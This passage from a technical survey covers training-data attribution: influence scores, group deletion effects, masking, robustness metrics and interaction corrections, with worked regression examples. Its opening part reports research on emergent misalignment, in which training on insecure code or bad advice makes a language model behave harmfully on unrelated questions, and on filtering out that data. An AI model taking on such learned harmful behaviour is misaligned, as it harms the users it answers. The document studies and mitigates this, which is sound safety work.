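Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four data sets of bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty arithmetic, each mixed half and half with harmless examples. After training a model with 7 billion parameters on a mixture, they ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait, removed the highest or lowest ranked, and retrained. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 100.

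Kowal and colleagues tested the lists directly by changing the data that the scores had selected. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% sometimes produced a worse model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the whole mixture gave a rating of about 1, and the top-ranked examples alone gave a rating roughly ten times as high.

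The results section of *Concept Influence* reports that concept queries beat ordinary loss queries on all four data sets, but its abstract calls the two comparable. On three of the data sets, the scores from the two kinds of query had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used the same model and curvature approximation.

The lists can differ, as they did for one model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by theme. When they used the loss as the query, the most influential themes included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they used the concept direction, the most influential themes included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came mostly from the harmful half of the data.

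Half of each mixture was harmful by design, so Kowal and colleagues also tried a more realistic data set of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. A much simpler filter gave the best result. It measures how strongly each training text activates the concept direction and uses no gradients. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this filter rated safest still scored 67, and its "evil" rating was 0.8.

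The simple filter also took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the concept query. It measures how closely a text resembles the trait, not how training on the text would change the model, and it sometimes failed on the faulty arithmetic, where the harmful examples did not resemble the trait. Its success on the conversations shows that resemblance alone can be enough to filter well, so a good filtering result does not prove that influence scores are accurate.

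#### One component of the model

The narrowest query concerns a single part of the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

For their query $q$, Chen and colleagues used a measure of how well one head performs this task. They also restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own parameters, which the subscript $h$ marks:

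$$\Delta q\approx\nabla_h q^{\top}H_h^{-1}\nabla_h\ell_i .$$

The restricted score leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on earlier heads that record which token came before, so a training text may help it by improving one of those heads.

Chen and colleagues computed the scores for four models with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the stretch of training in which induction heads form. They then repeated that stretch with the same seeds and data order, but ignored or duplicated up to 10% of the training samples. Ignoring the highest-scoring samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random samples had almost no effect.

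The heads eventually reached similar strength in all cases, and they continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the samples during part of the training. The top-ranked samples therefore affected how fast the heads formed, but no small set of texts was necessary for them to form. Someone who looked only at the final models could have concluded that these samples did not matter.

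The interventions also affected in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This ability improved when the heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that other factors may be involved. For example, texts that are useful for training induction heads may also teach other parts of the model to use context, so changing the texts does not isolate the heads' effect.

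Many of the top-ranked samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless characters, which suggested that repetition was the important feature. To test this, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 top samples from the smallest model and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score of all four models by 10% to 16% by the end of the stretch. Because the new text shared the patterns but not the original content, the result supports the interpretation that repetition mattered, as well as the scores themselves.

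It is harder to explain why patterns from the largest model's own top samples raised its score by only 2.6%, when patterns from the smallest model raised it by 9.8%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the same patterns work at every model size. But if the scores and the pattern descriptions were equally good for both models, the largest model's own patterns should have worked about as well as the smallest model's.

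## Finding groups of examples that single scores miss

Most of the retraining tests in the previous section removed many examples at once, but the scores used to select them each measured the effect of a single example. Adding these scores gives the correct group effect only if each example's effect stays the same when the others are removed. In practice, one example can substitute for another, hide its effect or cancel it out.

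### Two outliers that hide each other

Suppose someone enters the point (5,1) twice in the earlier ridge regression, so the data are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (5,1) and (5,1), again with λ = 1. The Hessian is 65, the products of input and label add up to 24, and the slope is 24/65 = 0.369.

| Deleted | Actual shift | Sum of exact single shifts | Sum of first-order estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of (5,1) | +0.106 | +0.106 | +0.065 |
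| Both copies of (5,1) | +0.564 | +0.212 | +0.130 |
| (3,3) | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.087 |
| (2,2) and (3,3) | −0.158 | −0.143 | −0.126 |
| (3,3) and one copy of (5,1) | −0.047 | +0.004 | −0.022 |

Deleting one copy of (5,1) raises the slope by only 0.106, because the other copy still keeps the slope low. Deleting the second copy raises it by another 0.458, the same shift as deleting (5,1) from the original four-point data. The two single effects add up to 0.212, but deleting both copies raises the slope by 0.564.

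Taken alone, each copy looks about as influential as (3,3), which agrees with the other good points. Cook's distance is 0.41 for each copy, below the usual limit of 1, although it was 4.3 when the point appeared only once. Deleting both copies together gives a distance of 11.6. Statisticians call this masking. It can also occur when the outliers differ. If one copy were (4,1) instead, the slope shifts from deleting each point alone would add up to 0.234, while deleting both points would shift the slope by 0.523.

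Single scores can miss useful examples in the same way. If 50 documents state the same fact, a model trained without one of them can still learn the fact from the other 49. All 50 could then have scores near zero, even though the model would not know the fact if all of them were removed.

Examples with opposite effects on the slope can cancel each other out. Deleting (3,3) lowers the slope by 0.101, but deleting it together with a copy of (5,1) lowers the slope by only 0.047. Adding the two single effects gives a rise of 0.004, which has the wrong sign. Without (3,3), the line passes closer to (5,1), so deleting a copy then raises the slope by 0.055 instead of 0.106.

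### The exact effect of deleting a group

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact formula for deleting a group from a linear regression, and it carries over to ridge regression. Let $X_S$ hold the inputs of the deleted examples as rows, and let $e_S$ hold their residuals. Then

$$\theta_{-S}-\theta=-H^{-1}X_S^{\top}(I-M)^{-1}e_S,\qquad M=X_SH^{-1}X_S^{\top}.$$

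For a single example, this reduces to the earlier division by $1-h_i$. For a group, the diagonal entries of $M$ are the examples' leverages. Each off-diagonal entry is a cross-leverage, the rate at which the fitted value at one example changes with the label of another. When every cross-leverage is zero, the group's effect is exactly the sum of the single-example effects.

The inverse can be expanded as $I+M+M^2+\dots$, and the first-order estimate keeps only the $I$. Correcting each example for its own leverage uses the diagonal of $M$ but ignores the off-diagonal entries. This correction can make a sum of estimates less accurate. For (3,3) with one copy of (5,1), the uncorrected first-order estimates give −0.022, which at least has the right sign.

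For $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, the group effect is

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one copy. Each copy of (5,1) has a leverage of 25/65 = 0.385, so deleting both has 5.33 times the effect of deleting one. As $ch$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. The largest eigenvalue of $M$, which is 0.77 for this pair, plays the part that leverage plays for a single example.

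Rescaled influence functions are sums of single Newton steps, so they also predict 0.212 here. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that such a sum stays close to the full Newton step if different examples overlap very little. These two copies overlap too much for the theorem to cover even one deletion.

### Why sums often rank groups correctly

The five-point data are an extreme case. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested whether first-order sums fail as badly on real data. They trained penalised logistic regressions on five data sets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and links between chemicals and diseases. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group in turn.

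Many of the groups were chosen to make the estimates fail. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of examples with similar inputs or gradients, and others consisted of examples with extreme influence on a test example. Even so, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every data set and every quantity measured. The predicted sizes were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, though not consistently so for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

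A Newton step that left the whole group out of the Hessian came much closer to the retraining results. Most of the first-order error therefore came from including the group when computing the curvature. As with single examples, first-order estimates still rank groups correctly if their leverages are similar, because the error then multiplies every group's effect by a similar factor.

However, this factor can differ between groups. In the five-point data, the first-order sums for the pair (2,2) and (3,3) and for the two copies of (5,1) are nearly equal in size, at 0.126 and 0.130, but the true effects are 0.158 and 0.564, respectively. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the fit in the direction of the deleted ones. Koh and colleagues used this to construct data in which the predicted and actual effects of deleting copies were poorly correlated. In another artificial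 data set, where the model had several parameters, some groups had predicted and actual effects of opposite sign.

They also scored naturally occurring groups. In the chemical and disease data, automatic rules had labelled the texts, and the texts labelled by each rule formed a group. A rule's influence depended on how many texts it labelled, but not on how often it was right. Each rule gave only one kind of label, so removing a rule that labelled many texts changed the balance between the two classes. A group's score can therefore reflect its size and labels more than the quality of its examples.

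For a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, by contrast, the number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, so the estimates were still useful but less reliable than for the constructed groups.

### Reversing a conclusion by dropping a little data

Koh and colleagues started with a group and estimated its effect. An economist may instead want to know whether removing some small group could overturn a published result. Checking every group is impractical even for small studies. With 400 observations, there are about a billion ways to drop four, and rerunning the analysis for each would take more than 33 years at one second per run.

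Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use the additivity of first-order estimates to search quickly:

1. Express the conclusion as a number whose sign decides it. If the conclusion is that a policy raises income, the number is the estimated effect. If it is that the effect is statistically significant, the number is the end of the confidence interval nearest zero.
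2. Calculate the derivative of this number with respect to each observation's weight.
3. Sort the observations by how far dropping each one would push the number towards zero. Starting from the top, add up the estimates until the predicted change reverses the conclusion or the list reaches an agreed limit, such as 1% of the data.
4. Drop those observations and repeat the original analysis once.

The last step removes the approximation error for the chosen set. If the conclusion reverses, the analyst has found a small set that overturns it, which proves that the result is fragile, however rough the estimates were. If it does not reverse, the test has not proved that the result is robust, because some other set of the same size might still reverse it.

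One of their examples is a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico, with about 16,500 observations. A single observation determines whether the estimated average effect on household profit is positive or negative. However, the original estimate was not statistically significant, as Giordano (2022) notes in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, a talk on the same work, so its sign was never well established. An Oregon study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, is a stronger case. Less than 1% of the data determines the sign of the estimated effect on some health outcomes, even though the original estimates were very precise.

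A precise estimate can be this fragile even without outliers. Suppose a million normally distributed measurements have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors from zero. Dropping the largest 1% lowers the mean by about 0.027, which makes it negative. More data would shrink the standard error but not this drop, because the number of measurements in the largest 1% grows in proportion to the sample. The fragility therefore depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the data.

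Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that fails the test as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it. Their test concerns data that may be missing for a reason, such as families who moved away or refused to answer, while a standard error describes the variation expected from random sampling. Some results they examined held when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. In a study of cash transfers, trimming extreme outcomes did not necessarily make the results less sensitive.

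### When the highest scores miss the most influential set

Hu and colleagues prove that a greedy search, which takes the examples with the highest scores, can fail even in linear regression. It can miss the single most influential example if that example has high leverage, because first-order scores understate the influence of high-leverage examples the most. Correcting every score for leverage fixes this, but the two examples with the highest corrected scores may still not be the most influential pair.

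For example, suppose we add two copies of (2,−1) to the five-point data, which makes the slope 0.274. An analyst wants to know whether deleting two points could raise it above 0.4.

| Deleted | New slope | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of (2,−1) | 0.319 | +0.045 |
| One copy of (5,1) | 0.313 | +0.039 |
| Both copies of (2,−1) | 0.369 | +0.095 |
| One copy of each | 0.386 | +0.112 |
| Both copies of (5,1) | 0.435 | +0.161 |

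The copies of (2,−1) have the largest single effects, so the greedy search drops them and gets a slope of 0.369. Dropping both copies of (5,1) instead raises the slope above 0.4. Those points have higher leverage, so the second deletion changes the slope much more than the first. Relying on the greedy search, the analyst would wrongly conclude that dropping two points can't raise the slope above 0.4.

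An adaptive search deletes the highest-scoring example, recalculates the scores of the others, and repeats. Here it first deletes a copy of (2,−1). After that, (5,1) has the higher score, so the search deletes one copy of it and reaches 0.386. This is an improvement, but the search still misses the best pair because it never undoes its first choice. It would find that pair if it treated each set of duplicates as one candidate.

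Hu and colleagues found that adaptive searches consistently helped on real data, including for classifiers and neural networks. They describe the gain as partial and stress how much computation the searches require. Updating the scores after each deletion takes little computation in linear regression, but in a neural network each update can require another round of training and another pass over the data.

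A method can also get a good linear datamodelling score, which is measured on random subsets, and still miss a small set of examples that matter mainly in combination.

### Corrections for interaction

Two methods from 2026 adjust a group estimate for interaction without retraining, and they correct different parts of the calculation.

#### Curvature of the query

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order parameter shift and add the curvature of the query, using the second-order term described earlier. Let $u_i=H^{-1}g_i$ be the estimated shift from deleting example $i$. The estimate for a group is then

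$$\Delta q\approx\sum_{i\in S}\nabla q^{\top}u_i+\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_qu_j .$$

The double sum covers every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. If the query's loss curves upwards, a pair's term is positive when the two examples shift the parameters the same way and negative when they shift them in opposite directions. In logistic regression, similar examples usually give a positive term if their labels match and a negative one if their labels differ.

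This correction does not fix masking. The slope in the five-point data is linear in the parameter, so $H_q$ is zero and the estimate for the two copies of (5,1) stays at 0.130. If the query is instead the loss on a new point, (4,4), deleting both copies lowers that loss by 3.15. The first-order estimate of the drop is 1.31, and the correction makes it less accurate by changing it to 1.18. The corrected formula would be exact if the estimated shift in the slope were right.

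Heo and colleagues nevertheless found that the corrected estimates ranked groups much better. They built groups of similar examples for six combinations of data and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network, and retrained from scratch without each group. The corrected estimates had the highest rank correlation with the actual change in test loss in all six, in one case 0.67 higher than that of the first-order estimates. Adding an earlier correction for the parameter shift either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

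The correction is particularly useful for choosing data to add, where near-duplicates bring diminishing returns. Heo and colleagues used it to select 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples for further training of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They made a separate selection for each of seven tasks. At each step, they chose the example that would help most given those already selected.

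| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first-order scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| With the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Selecting the examples with the highest first-order scores did worse than selecting at random. In a smaller experiment with images of digits, the top-scoring examples came mostly from a few classes, so the retrained network had seen little of the others. Adding the interaction term kept the classes about as varied as random selection did. On GSM8K, however, it did worse than two methods that chose texts similar to the task, which scored about 58.

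#### Clusters within the group

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group with a total score of zero may contain examples that all have no effect, or two subsets with large opposite effects. They measure how much the members' scores differ by taking half their variance. In all three models they tested, random groups containing 1% of the data tended to have larger errors in the first-order estimate when the variance was higher.

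Their estimator splits the group into clusters with similar gradients and adds up the estimated parameter shifts within each cluster. It keeps the directions of these combined shifts but recalculates how far to move along each one, using the curvature without the group's contribution. The result is a Newton step restricted to those few directions. The five-point model has only one direction, so even a single cluster gives the exact shift of 0.564 for the two copies of (5,1).

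The variance can reveal cancellation but not duplication, so it would not have helped detect the error for that pair. Both copies have the same score, which makes their variance zero even though the first-order estimate is less than a quarter of the true effect.

With two clusters, the median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression on dogs and fish with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network with 1% removed. Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining, so the figures don't measure how well the method predicts a newly trained model. They also used random groups, which seldom contain every member of a small cluster of duplicates, so the hardest cases for single scores remain mostly untested.

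### Examples that top every list

Analysts can also misread a high-ranking example as specific to one query. The score is the dot product of $H^{-1}\nabla q$ with the example's gradient, so it grows in proportion to the gradient's length. Suppose $H^{-1}\nabla q$ and most gradients have length 1, but one gradient has length 50. A typical example closely related to the query might have a cosine of 0.6 with $H^{-1}\nabla q$, and so score 0.6. The example with the long gradient scores 2.5 with a cosine of only 0.05. It can therefore rank near the top for almost any query, even one on an unrelated subject.

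Such a score may be correct, since a badly fitted or mislabelled example may affect many predictions, and deleting it may be worthwhile. But its high rank does not by itself explain one particular output. In a model with a single parameter, like the five-point regression, ranking the examples by size of score gives the same order for every prediction, so the ranking contains no information about the query.

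An analyst can reduce the dominance of these examples in several ways, each of which discards something.

| Remedy | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Rescale every training gradient to length 1 | The size of each effect; short texts also gain an advantage |
| Divide each score by the square root of the example's self-influence | The size of each effect, measured with the curvature taken into account |
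| Subtract the example's average score over many unrelated queries | Any effect that the queries share; examples with long gradients can still have large differences |
| Divide that difference by the example's usual variation across queries | Both the shared effect and the size of the specific one |
| List the dominant examples separately | Nothing if the analyst reports both lists, but the cut-off is arbitrary |

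LESS, a data-selection method that Heo and colleagues used for comparison, takes the first approach and ranks examples by the cosine between compressed gradients. In the Llama experiment it averaged 61.2, better than the first-order scores but below random selection. On one set of algebra questions, its accuracy was under 9%, compared with about 25% for random selection. LESS also leaves out the curvature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling. Even so, removing the influence of gradient length is not enough to produce a good set of examples, because the top of the list can still be full of near-duplicates.

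### Signs that single scores are misleading

Most of these checks require only a few extra fits. If a network is too large to retrain, an analyst can run them on a smaller model or by training further from the final parameters, though the results may differ from those of full retraining.

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain near-duplicates or many examples from one source | They mask or replace one another | Delete the whole cluster and refit, even if every member has a low score |
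| The largest eigenvalue of $M$ for a group is above about 0.5 | The remaining data barely constrain the fit in some direction | Take a Newton step without the group's curvature, then refit to confirm |
| A group's small total comes from large positive and negative scores | Cancellation | Delete the positive and negative members separately, then together |
| The ranking changes after the top example is deleted | The scores depend on one another | Recalculate the scores after each deletion and compare the resulting set with the original list |
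| A search finds no small set that reverses a conclusion | The search missed a set whose members interact | Repeat it adaptively, with each cluster of similar examples as one candidate |
| The same examples lead the lists for unrelated queries | Long gradients | Compare the list with those for random queries, then rank again with rescaled gradients |
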